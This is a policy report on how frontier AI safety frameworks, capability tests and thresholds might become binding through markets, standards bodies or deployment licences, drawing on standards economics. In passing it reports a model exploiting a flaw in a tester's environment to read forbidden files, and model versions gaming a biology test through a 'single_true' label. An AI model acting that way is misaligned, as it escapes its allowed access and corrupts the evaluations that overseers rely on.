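# Whether frontier AI safety practices will be fixed by market adoption or by deployment licensing

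## Frontier safety practices and what it means for one to become binding

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. The companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test them before release for abilities that could cause mass harm, and publish policies on what they will do if they find any. Developers worked out most of these practices themselves, from 2023 onwards. People now disagree about how the practices should become binding and who should decide how strict they are.

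*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons for treating frontier models as a special case. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. A developer cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once many people have access to it. Capabilities also spread quickly through theft, leaks or imitation. The paper's definition covers any model that could have dangerous capabilities, even if nobody has yet shown that it does, because many of the precautions have to start before anyone knows whether it has them.

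Most of the practices fit together in a sequence. A capability test measures whether a model can do something dangerous, such as finding unknown flaws in well-defended software. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer must apply stronger protection. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written for a group of over 30 countries and international organisations, calls this link between ability and protection an if-then commitment. For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices make a weapon, then the developer adds security measures, controls on use and real-time monitoring. A company's safety framework is the published policy that contains its tests, thresholds and promised responses. At least 12 companies had one by November 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI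 Safety Report*).

Developers layer safeguards so that one can fail without disaster. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), watch for misuse after release, and sometimes restrict who may use the model. Security for model weights protects the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who copies them can run the model outside the developer's control. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report of test results released with that model, lists encryption and tighter access controls for saved copies of the model.

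Two further practices let outsiders learn what happened. An incident report records a case in which building or running a model caused harm or nearly did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models, for example, includes a low-severity case in which the model exploited a flaw in an outside tester's environment to read files it should not have reached. In an outside audit, a third party checks whether the developer did what it promised in its framework. Audits are the least developed of these practices, and in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues found no standardised ones. Outside testing of the models themselves is more developed.

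### From a biology test to a release decision

The risk of biological weapons shows how thresholds, tests and safeguards connect. OpenAI rates a model High if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, and Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or could complete the whole engineering cycle without a human. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* card records that in 2025 the company applied its safeguards for High models to the product without definitive evidence that it had reached the High threshold. Anthropic and Google DeepMind took similar precautions that year because their tests could not rule out the danger.

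OpenAI ran four tests at the High level for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, and based the bar for each test on the performance of human experts.

| Test | Expert bar | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors planted in published lab protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 41% | 45% |
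| Tacit laboratory knowledge, 60 questions | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols, 156 questions | 36% | 48% | 63% |

The last column matters because a refusal hides whether a model could have answered correctly. Astra refused many of the tacit-knowledge questions, and OpenAI cautiously counted every refusal as a correct answer, which moved the third test from below the bar to above it. With Astra above three of the four bars, OpenAI treated it as High.

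For the Critical level, OpenAI had Astra predict the results of laboratory experiments, such as how well newly described bat coronaviruses enter the cells of various mammals. Astra fell short on all four tests. Its best score on the coronavirus test was 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75, and it scored 0.528 against 0.600 on a test about the protein shells of a virus used in gene therapy. These thresholds are less firmly grounded than the ones in the table, since OpenAI described three of them as difficult to set and relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

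People then have to turn the scores into a decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model rated High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the model's risks. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews a report on capabilities and another on safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership.

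Outside testing can change a model before its release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI its preliminary findings four days later. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version of the model with its classifiers switched off refused only 2.1% of requests for help in getting past the screening of DNA orders, whereas previous pre-release models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every such request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Nothing in the arrangement that SecureBio describes gave it the power to block the release.

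Anthropic takes a similar approach with its own thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that its newest model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Three months earlier it had called the same judgement about the preceding model "much less clear" than for earlier models. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, the September finding depends mostly on exercises in which people worked with the model and found its strategic judgement and ideas inadequate. Such exercises are harder for an outsider to rerun than a test with a fixed set of questions.

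Anthropic then released one model in two forms. Fable 5.1, for the general public, has extra blocks on biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1, for vetted users, has looser ones. The company also decides how strict the blocks are. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company deliberately launched the earlier Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, a restriction it later narrowed.

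At both companies, then, the developer picked the tests, placed the bar, interpreted the result and made the release decision.

### Three routes, and what a licence is

Market adoption means that a practice spreads without legal compulsion, because companies copy it or because customers, insurers or investors expect it. Some copying has already happened. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR, a group that evaluates AI models, with first proposing the kind of policy that OpenAI drew on.

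In a standards body, interested parties negotiate a common rule. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to pilot practices with academics and civil society. They wanted a wider process, including safety experts and consumer representatives, to turn those practices into standards. A legislature can later rely on such standards, as European product-safety law has done since the 1980s. The law states the aim, and standards supply the technical detail.

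The remaining route is the deployment licence, a government permission that a developer must have before releasing a model. In the version Anderljung and colleagues describe, a developer would get and keep the licence by demonstrating compliance with specified safety standards, much as a drug company must properly test a medicine before selling it.

Governments have several other powers that are easy to confuse with licensing. A duty to disclose requires a developer to publish information or send it to an authority. A duty to be tested requires the developer to hand the model to a government or independent evaluator, but the developer may release it whatever the evaluator finds. A power to withdraw lets an authority take a model off the market after release, usually because the developer has broken a rule.

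Of the four arrangements, only licensing prevents a developer from releasing a model if the government office does nothing. An understaffed office would therefore delay harmless models under licensing and miss dangerous ones under the other three.

A deployment licence also does not cover the period before release, when companies use their models internally and thieves can steal them. For these reasons Anderljung and colleagues considered a separate, more intrusive licence for development.

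### Four degrees of bindingness

A practice can hold a developer more or less tightly. It helps to separate four degrees:

1. A habit that the company may drop. OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported.
2. A norm whose breach costs the company customers, insurance or reputation. No court enforces it, and it has little force unless outsiders can see the breach.
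3. A legal duty to publish a safety framework and follow it. The company still writes the framework. Codification, the writing of an existing private practice into law, has so far mostly produced duties of roughly this kind, with California and the European Union in the lead.
4. A legal condition of release. The developer must satisfy the rule before the model goes out, and someone other than the developer decides whether it has.

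Of these routes, only licensing corresponds to a single degree, the fourth. Market adoption can make a practice binding to the second degree, but no further unless a legislature then codifies it. A standard can be binding to the second degree as a voluntary certificate, or to the third or fourth if a statute incorporates it.

One company's safety practices can also be binding to different degrees. Anthropic tests its models under its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which it wrote voluntarily, and keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the California and EU rules. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that most risk-management initiatives were still voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements.

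### Form and content

A rule can fix the form of a practice without fixing its content. It can require a framework, a test and a published report without specifying how hard the test must be, where the threshold lies or what the developer must do on crossing it.

The frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compared are similar in form but differ widely in content. Under its framework, Meta does not release a model whose risk is High and stops developing one whose risk is Critical. OpenAI's framework allows the release of a High model with safeguards. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sets its thresholds by scores on public benchmarks. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, according to a passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and released it with strengthened safeguards. Meta and OpenAI define their levels differently, so this does not show that OpenAI is laxer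 than Meta. But both companies would satisfy a law that required only a framework with thresholds.

The wording within a single framework can be just as open to interpretation. The phrase "sufficiently minimized", for example, sets no numerical limit on risk. The 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the safeguards against misuse. Aviation and nuclear power regulators use explicit numerical limits on risk, which AI developers' frameworks typically lack.

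A law that specifies the content of a safety practice can end up requiring tests that no longer work. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the four tests in the table because models now score too high for the results to be informative. It has already retired two older tests at the Critical level. In one, the model had to identify the proteins that bind to a target without knowing how many there were, but some versions inferred the number from a label in the test software that included the phrase "single_true". A statute that named this test would have kept requiring it until the legislature amended the statute.

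But a developer that is free to replace outdated tests can also replace inconvenient ones, and outsiders may not be able to tell which it has done. Someone with enough expertise and no stake in an easy pass has to keep the content up to date.

One question is whether market adoption, a standards body or a deployment licence will end up fixing the practices of frontier developers. Another is which of these would keep safety evaluation rigorous. The answers can differ because a route could prevail by fixing only the form of the practices. Every developer would then have a safety framework, while the tests behind it grew easier to pass.

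## What the economics of standards says about markets, committees and governments

Economists have studied since the 1980s how an industry comes to share one design. Their usual examples are modems, video formats and phone networks, where products have to work together to be useful. If a common safety practice would benefit each frontier AI developer, they face a similar choice about whose practice to share, since each would prefer its own.

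*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe 2011) describes four ways firms can end up compatible. In market adoption, each firm adopts the design it likes until one prevails. Firms can also negotiate in a standards body, which economists call a committee. Someone with enough power, such as a dominant company or a government, can impose a design. Or firms can keep their separate designs and make them work together, with converters or by supporting several systems at once. Anthropic does something similar when it keeps one safety framework of its own and another for California and EU law.

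A deployment licence is stricter than the government standards in most of this literature, where the government tells firms which design to use but doesn't inspect each product before it goes on sale.

### Two firms and two designs

Farrell and Simcoe reduce the problem to two firms, each with its own design. If both use the same design, each gets a payoff of C, and the firm whose design was chosen gets an extra D. If they use different designs, each gets B, which is smaller than C.

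D can come from patents, a head start in making the product, or customers who already use the design. For a safety practice, it might come from the work a developer has put into its own tests and thresholds. If Meta and OpenAI had to share one definition of a High model, for example, at least one of them would have to rewrite its framework.

This is a coordination game, in which each side does best by matching the other, though they may disagree about which match is best. Suppose each firm must decide once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep its own design or switch to the other's. If both switch, they have swapped designs and are still incompatible, so each gets B.

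| | Firm 2 insists | Firm 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 insists | B for each | C + D for firm 1, C for firm 2 |
| Firm 1 yields | C for firm 1, C + D for firm 2 | B for each |

There are two stable outcomes, and in each of them one firm insists while the other yields. But nothing in the game tells the firms which of them should yield. Since they are in identical positions, the natural solution to look at is one where each insists with the same probability, p. A firm will only leave its choice to chance if insisting and yielding pay the same on average:

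p × B + (1 − p) × (C + D) = p × C + (1 − p) × B

The left side is the average payoff from insisting and the right side is the average payoff from yielding. Solving for p gives:

p = (C − B + D) / (2(C − B) + D)

The firms coordinate when exactly one of them insists, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The results below are for C − B = 2.

| D | Each firm insists | They coordinate | Both insist | Both yield |
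|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 67% | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| 6 | 80% | 32% | 64% | 4% |

A bigger prize for winning makes coordination less likely and changes how it fails. When D is 0, the firms are as likely to fail because both accept the other's design as because both insist on their own. When D is 6, nearly all failures happen because both insist. Each firm can then expect B + 1.6 on average, less than the B + 2 it would get if it could settle the matter by accepting the other's design. *Forking, Fragmentation, and Splintering* (Simcoe and Watson, 2019) finds the same in a slightly different version of the game, where both firms would prefer either agreed outcome to the gamble.

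The downward trend is more reliable than the individual percentages. When D is 0, the firms have no conflict, so in practice they would solve the problem with a phone call. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, warn that this way of solving the model may be too pessimistic, because it makes it as hard as possible for each firm to match the other. They add that it can still represent a more realistic case in which firms are unsure of each other's payoffs.

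### The committee, the race and the hybrid

Real firms usually have more than one chance to agree on a standard. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares what happens when they use that time to talk and when they use it to try to move first.

In the committee, firms negotiate before committing irreversibly to a design, so no one is locked into an incompatible design while talks continue. At each meeting, a firm can concede or hold out. Economists call this a war of attrition because delay hurts both sides, but the first to concede gives up its preferred design.

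In the market, the firms don't talk, and each can commit irrevocably to its own design at any time. If one commits first, the other follows, because its payoff from following (C) is higher than its payoff from incompatible designs (B). If both commit at once, they are stuck with two designs. Farrell and Simcoe liken this to a game in which two people can grab the same dollar and both do badly if they grab it at the same time.

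Farrell and Saloner found that the committee takes longer but is more likely to achieve coordination, and that it gives the better result overall even after allowing for the value of speed. They then looked at a hybrid, where the firms talk but either can break off and commit to its own design. In their model, the hybrid does better than the committee. The more coordination matters relative to the conflict over whose design wins, the more the hybrid behaves like a committee.

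A small calculation shows how these results can arise. Let B be 0, C be 2 and D be 2, so that a winner gets 4 and a loser gets 2. The firms get nothing until they settle the matter, and each round of delay takes 10% off the value of settling it. In the race, a firm can commit to its own design or wait. In the committee, it can concede or hold out, and if both concede in the same round they have to meet again. In the hybrid, a firm can concede, hold out or commit. If both firms follow the same strategy, the games come out like this:

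| Method | Chance of coordinating | Average number of rounds | Value to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 63% | 1.3 | 1.84 |
| Committee | 100% | 6.1 | 1.98 |
| Hybrid | 68% | 1.3 | 1.99 |
| Coin toss at the start | 100% | 1 | 3.00 |

The race is quick, but it leaves the firms incompatible more than a third of the time. The committee always reaches agreement eventually, because the talks have no deadline, but the delay removes almost all of the benefit. Each firm can expect slightly less than the 2 it would get by losing immediately. The hybrid is faster than the committee but doesn't guarantee coordination, and its expected payoff here is only slightly higher. If D falls to 0.5, a firm in the hybrid commits unilaterally in about 22% of rounds instead of 50%, and the chance of coordinating rises to 92%. Farrell and Saloner's own results don't depend on these particular numbers.

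The coin toss, an immediate random choice, does best of all. Farrell and Simcoe (2009) point out in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* that it also beats the committee in the symmetric version of the 1988 model, where firms learn nothing by waiting because they know everything about each other from the start.

The hybrid is common in practice. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards, has the informal motto "rough consensus and running code". Firms are supposed to build and try out implementations before the committee has settled every point. In the 1990s, makers of 56K modems fought a standards war that ended when they adopted a formal standard combining elements of both technologies.

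Frontier safety already looks like a hybrid of market and committee. Developers published their own frameworks before any standards body had agreed on one, and they can keep doing so while standards bodies deliberate. If Farrell and Saloner's result applies, this needn't hurt the talks. But their model has only two participants, who both want a common standard and know each other's payoffs, and each of these assumptions matters to the result.

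Delays can become much worse with more participants. Farrell and Klemperer cite work by Bulow and Klemperer on wars of attrition in which a player that concedes gains nothing until others concede too. A standards body that needs near-unanimity is in this situation, and its talks can last a very long time. A standards body for frontier safety could include a dozen or more companies, as well as outside experts.

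Simcoe and Watson use "forking" for cases where one firm wants compatibility and another wants to avoid it, often because compatibility would bring more competition. The first firm keeps trying to match the second, which keeps changing to stay incompatible. Negotiation can't settle this, because there is no outcome that both prefer. It usually ends when a court or a major customer changes the firms' payoffs, or when the market moves on to something else.

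### Can a committee find the better design?

In the 1988 model, neither design can be better than the other. Farrell and Simcoe added differences in quality in 2009. In their version, each firm knows the quality of its own proposal but not of its rival's. When one firm concedes, both receive a payoff proportional to the quality of the winning proposal, but the winner's share, W, is larger than the loser's, L.

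A firm with a better proposal gains more from winning, so it will hold out longer. The firm with the weaker proposal therefore concedes first, and the committee ends up with the better one. The delay before this happens grows in proportion to what Farrell and Simcoe call vested interest, (W − L)/L, where W is the winner's gain and L is the loser's. The delay is short when the two gains are close, but when the winner gains far more, it can outweigh the benefit of getting the better proposal.

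In this model, making the firms more impatient doesn't help them. They concede sooner, but each month of waiting also reduces their payoff by more, and the two effects cancel exactly.

There are two reasons to be careful about applying this to safety. First, the better proposal wins in the model only because quality is the sole reason to hold out. Farrell and Simcoe note that large firms may care less than small ones about having a standard at all, and could outlast them with a worse proposal. A developer content with its own framework could do the same. Second, the model measures results by the firms' payoffs. A safety test mainly protects people outside the company, so a committee of developers could reliably choose the proposal that suits developers best.

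When members of a standards body can't agree on a full standard, they sometimes settle for an incomplete one, according to Farrell and Simcoe (2011). They may leave options open to each vendor, or agree on a "framework" that covers only the parts where they could compromise. For frontier safety, the easy compromise would be to require every developer to have thresholds and tests, but let each company decide how strict to make them. A standards body could then report success even though it had standardized only the form of the practice.

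Even so, committees produce a large share of the standards in use. Farrell and Simcoe cite a study, carried out with Intel, that identified 250 compatibility standards in a typical laptop. An estimated 20% came from individual companies, 44% from consortia, which are smaller and less formal groups of firms, and 36% from accredited standards organisations. This example suggests that firms with conflicting interests agree quite often, but it counts only the standards that made it into a product and leaves out failed negotiations.

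### How markets tip and how they get stuck

Customers often decide which of two firms' designs wins. In their 1985 paper *Network Externalities, Competition and Compatibility*, Katz and Shapiro modelled competition between firms whose products become more valuable to each user as more people use them. Buyers in such a market care about which network others will join, so a network can win because buyers expect it to. Tipping is the point after which a lead in adoption draws in everyone else.

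If markets tip, a safety practice would need only a sufficient lead to spread without a law. But Simcoe and Watson stress that many markets that ought to tip on this theory never do. For example, US mobile phones didn't work in Europe for many years because carriers there had adopted different transmission standards.

In a model that Farrell and Saloner published in 1985, users decide one after another whether to adopt a new technology. If all would gain from it and each knows what the others want, the first user can safely adopt it, because that user can work out that the second will follow, and then the rest. Farrell and Klemperer find this fairly convincing for two groups of users but much less so for many. With many, the first user has to rely on a long chain of reasoning by other people, which often fails in practice.

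When a large user adopts a standard, that alone may make it worthwhile for others to follow. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that, other things being equal, a market with at least one highly concentrated layer is less likely to get stuck in a bad outcome. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so a practice that one or two of them adopt has a better chance of spreading than it would in an industry of hundreds of small firms.

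Excess inertia means staying with an inferior standard because nobody will move first. In the 1985 model, it can happen when users don't know how much the others want to switch. Two firms may both mildly favour a change, but each waits for the other to go first. Talking doesn't necessarily solve this. Farrell and Saloner later compared such users to penguins at the edge of the ice, who all want to fish but fear that the first one in will meet a predator. An early mover can also lose the benefits of the old network before the new one has grown.

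Fax machines date from 1843, but incompatible systems held them back for over a century, until manufacturers agreed on a standard in the late 1970s. Stereo sound on AM radio spread slowly because several comparable standards competed and none attracted enough early adopters for others to follow. Radio stations avoided coordinating openly for fear of antitrust law, and the US communications regulator chose not to take the lead. Andy Grove, the head of Intel, had a rule of thumb that an incompatible improvement must be "ten times better" to succeed.

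But a standard that persists isn't necessarily a bad one, because switching has costs and people who have invested in the old standard lose when others abandon it. Farrell and Klemperer show that later users may even switch too readily, because they ignore the harm to people still using the old one. Economists call this excess momentum.

Farrell and Klemperer also distinguish inertia from what they call excess early power. Early adopters choose a standard that suits them, and later ones follow because they value compatibility more than their preferred standard. Each later adopter may act sensibly, and the result can still be worse than if the early adopters had waited or considered others' needs. This may be the more serious risk for frontier safety. A few companies wrote the first frameworks when they knew much less about their models, and later companies have reasons to copy those frameworks.

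#### The QWERTY dispute

The QWERTY keyboard is the standard example of a market stuck with the wrong design. The economic historian Paul David used it in the 1980s to argue that an early lead can lock in an inferior technology. On this view, typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout, so the rival Dvorak layout never got a fair chance.

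Liebowitz and Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for Dvorak's superiority was poor. They argued that markets will typically settle on the best available technology if the gain exceeds the cost of switching. They later added evidence from software, where successful programs tended to be those that trade reviewers had rated highly. Bresnahan and Greenstein had already argued in 1999 that success follows quality only when the market is wide open, and that high quality is necessary for success but doesn't guarantee it.

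The dispute is hard to settle with evidence because, as Farrell and Simcoe point out, the ideal experiment would assign early leads at random among technologies of clearly different quality, and it is hard to find anything close to that. They also note that users can settle on the right design but do so late, if they hold back for fear of backing the loser. For example, the advance announcement of a video disc format called DIVX temporarily slowed the adoption of DVD.

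Even if Liebowitz and Margolis are right, their argument is only limited reassurance about safety. Software buyers could read reviews and try the product, but hardly anyone outside an AI company can tell whether its biology tests are demanding. A company therefore has no obvious way to win customers with a better test.

### Delay at the Internet Engineering Task Force

The theory predicts that committees slow down as their members have more to gain by winning. Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, tested this at the IETF, which began in 1986 and whose early members were mostly academics and government researchers. As the internet became a business, the share of participants from private companies rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80% by 2001. In one committee, Microsoft and AOL both submitted proposals for instant messaging while they were competing in the market to set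 the standard for it.

To test whether having more companies involved slowed standards down, Simcoe compared two kinds of document that the IETF publishes. Standards carry its formal endorsement, which can help some companies and hurt others. Other documents contain experimental ideas or useful information. They go through the same review process, often in the same committee, but don't get the endorsement, so companies have little reason to fight over them. Simcoe used them as a control group because the technology may have become more complicated as more companies joined, which could also have slowed standards down.

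The data covered 2,601 drafts that authors submitted between 1993 and 2003 and revised at least once. Standards took 774 days on average and unendorsed documents took 595. Both slowed over time, standards by 49 days a year and unendorsed documents by 31, so much of the slowdown had nothing to do with fights over endorsement.

To isolate the delay caused by commercialisation, Simcoe measured the share of organisations on each committee's email list that were commercial, and called it the "suit-to-beard" ratio. A one-point rise in that share added 7.8 days more to the time taken to complete a standard than to the time for other documents. The commercial share rose by about 30 points over the period, so commercialisation added nearly eight months to a typical standard.

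The estimated effect was 5.4 days per point when Simcoe compared only documents from the same committee, and 12.3 days per point with a method that allowed for authors moving a controversial draft from one track to the other. The delays were longest in the areas closest to users' applications, where new products were appearing fastest. At lower levels, where the main protocols were already in place, companies had less to fight over.

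In Simcoe's main estimate, standards also took about five months longer when the proposal had an academic or nonprofit author, relative to other documents. Simcoe attributes this to such authors having less to trade, since they can't offer a patent licence or a favour in another committee. Proposals to bring academics and civil society into AI standards could run into the same problem. These participants may make the standards better, but they could find it hard to get their ideas accepted.

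Simcoe doesn't conclude that the delays were bad on balance. Some delay gives engineers time to improve a design, and the study doesn't measure how much the delays harmed users. The IETF also stayed in charge of internet standards while the internet grew enormously.

The length of the process is itself a problem for frontier AI. Anthropic assessed two successive models within three months in 2026. If a standard took 774 days, developers could release several generations of models before it was ready, and some of its tests would be out of date. The IETF isn't especially slow. Farrell and Simcoe's 2009 paper reports that the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, took an average of 87 months to produce a standard in 1991.

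One remedy is to start setting standards early, before firms have committed to rival designs. Farrell and Simcoe warn that companies have little reason to contribute at that stage, so the work falls to universities and public laboratories. It's already late to try this for frontier safety, because the largest developers have built their own frameworks and tests.

AI safety practices also differ from internet standards, which largely enforce themselves because a product that ignores them won't connect. Simcoe expects the link between conflict and coordination costs to carry over to certification programmes and codes of conduct. But in those settings the conflict might show up after the agreement, when firms break the code or set up a rival one. Firms might also forum-shop, taking a proposal to whichever body is likely to be most lenient. A quick agreement on AI safety could therefore be a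 bad sign, if the companies signed it because they didn't expect to be held to it.

### When somebody imposes a standard

An organization with enough power can set a standard without competing in the market or negotiating in a committee. For a long time, AT&T set the rules for connecting equipment to the US telephone network. Large customers can do something similar. Wal-Mart shaped the standard for radio-frequency identification tags by committing to one specification, and film studios helped end the contest between Blu-ray and HD-DVD.

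A dominant company can set a standard quickly, and it may be willing to pay for much of the change if it stands to collect much of the benefit. But it can also use its power against rivals, and outsiders find it hard to tell whether it is doing so. Farrell and Simcoe mention two studies of Intel's role in USB, the now universal computer connector. One presents Intel's decision to share the technology as efficient leadership. The other argues that Intel gained an advantage over competitors by delaying the release of information about how USB 2.0 connected to its chips.

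Governments can impose standards with more or less force. They can buy only products that follow a standard. They can pay people to adopt one without choosing the technology, as the 2009 US stimulus law did for electronic medical records. Or they can use their regulatory authority, as the US Federal Communications Commission did when it coordinated the switch from analogue to digital television.

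According to Farrell and Simcoe, government involvement is least controversial when everyone gains a lot by coordinating, there is little left to invent, and people are fairly sure which solution is best. Their examples are daylight saving time and which side of the road people drive on. They also see a possible reason for governments to step in when private control of a standard would give one company extreme market power, mainly because users couldn't coordinate on an alternative.

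Some economists see three dangers in letting governments choose standards in highly technical fields. The government may lack the expertise to choose well. The industry may capture the regulator, so that it serves the companies it is supposed to control. And everyone may be locked in to the government's choice even after better standards have appeared.

By these criteria, governments are better placed to set the form of frontier safety practices than their content. There is little left to invent in requiring developers to publish a framework and report their test results, but the right tests and thresholds are still being worked out. OpenAI found most of its thresholds for Critical biological capability hard to set. A government office that wrote such thresholds into law would be choosing among designs that nobody yet knows how to rank.

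This argument has a gap, because Farrell and Simcoe mostly consider cases where firms bear the losses from failing to coordinate. If a badly tested model causes mass harm, other people bear most of the losses. That makes the case for government intervention stronger than it is for modems, even though the government is no better informed.

#### Breaking a deadlock

A government can also help without knowing which proposal is best. In Farrell and Simcoe's 2009 model, a neutral party that cannot judge quality lets the firms argue for a while, then picks one of the two proposals at random if neither firm has conceded. This often works better than negotiating indefinitely or picking at random immediately, because firms with weak proposals concede during the wait.

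The neutral party should keep waiting while the talks are eliminating weak proposals fast enough to justify the delay. Suppose proposal quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a year's delay reduces the payoff by about 10%, and the winner's share is twice the loser's. Farrell and Simcoe's formula gives a deadline of about 14 months, by which time any firm with a proposal in the bottom third would have conceded. If the winner's share is four times the loser's, firms concede more slowly and the deadline should come after only about seven months. The neutral party should therefore step in sooner when firms have more to gain from winning rather than losing.

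Farrell and Simcoe suggest that the neutral party could be a large customer, a member of the standards body with a casting vote, or a government agency that must choose by a certain date but would accept an agreement reached before then. Firms also have more reason to improve their proposals when they expect a decision than in an open-ended negotiation, because the winner gets its reward sooner.

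A safety regulator couldn't copy this method exactly. In the model, either proposal is better than no standard, but this may not be true of safety tests. A test that every AI model passes could be worse than no common test if it led people to believe that dangerous models were safe. Whoever broke the deadlock would need enough expertise to reject such a test, even if they couldn't rank the other proposals.

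## The case for market adoption

Most people with the expertise to judge a safety test work for the developers. Supporters of market adoption conclude that developers should set the practices, while customers, insurers and outside experts press them to improve. They can also argue that this has largely happened. Developers had safety frameworks before any law required one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared nine sets of rules and found that the US state bills that passed were modest and mirrored industry practice.

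Dean Ball, who contributed to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argued for market adoption in detail in *What Should Be Done*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also published the essay on 26 June 2026. Ball disclosed that he would be taking a job at OpenAI, which has a stake in the outcome.

### How safety frameworks spread

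Three AI developers published safety frameworks that no law required. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI followed with a draft of its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

Later that month, sixteen companies at a government summit in Seoul promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined afterwards. Twelve of the twenty had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The index in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that six of the other eight had published no framework, including Mistral in France and Zhipu in China, while IBM had only summarised its existing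 practices and Samsung's framework was about AI that runs on its devices.

The number of developers with published frameworks has since stopped growing. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of these frameworks and still counted twelve developers in September 2026. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had no published framework, and told Mistral to publish a full one.

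Chinese companies have made looser promises. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that seventeen of them, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, pledged in December 2024 to assess the safety of their models before release, and that five others signed an updated pledge in July 2025. That same month, the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a framework for others to adopt, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk.

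Governments also helped spread these frameworks. The Seoul signatories had promised to publish before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and Bengio and colleagues found that over half of the twelve frameworks appeared in 2025. A state-backed industry alliance organised the first Chinese pledge. The Future of Life Institute's index also links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in the US and EU. Market adoption therefore explains the first three frameworks better than the nine that followed. The market also hasn't tipped, since not all other developers have followed the largest ones.

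### What later companies copied

METR looked for nine elements in the twelve frameworks:

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Oversight of whether the company follows its framework | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Set times for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
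| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Efforts to bring out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

Six frameworks have all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere's has only four. Every company promised some form of oversight and a way to revise its framework, which commits it to little, but fewer said when they would stop.

Elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full abilities during testing, is the least copied element and the one that has the most to do with rigour. Without it, a model can do badly on a test because the testers gave it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. A company that skips elicitation can therefore run the same test as its rivals and get a reassuringly low score.

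Companies also copied some concerns more than others. According to METR's summaries, eleven of the twelve frameworks cover chemical or biological weapons, but only six cover automated AI research, which could speed up the development of more dangerous models.

For biological weapons, some of the content of companies' safety frameworks spread along with the format. Microsoft, like Anthropic and OpenAI, set one of its thresholds at roughly the point where a model could help people with modest training make a known weapon. The companies could still judge the same model differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that frameworks differ in how often developers test and how much margin they leave between a test result and a threshold.

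### Customers and government buyers

A bank or hospital choosing an AI model can ask the supplier for evidence that the model is safe. If enough buyers do this, suppliers have to produce the evidence or lose sales. Something similar has already happened with information security. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 AI agents, which are products that carry out tasks with little supervision. Ten had no documented safety framework, but only five had no documented compliance standard.

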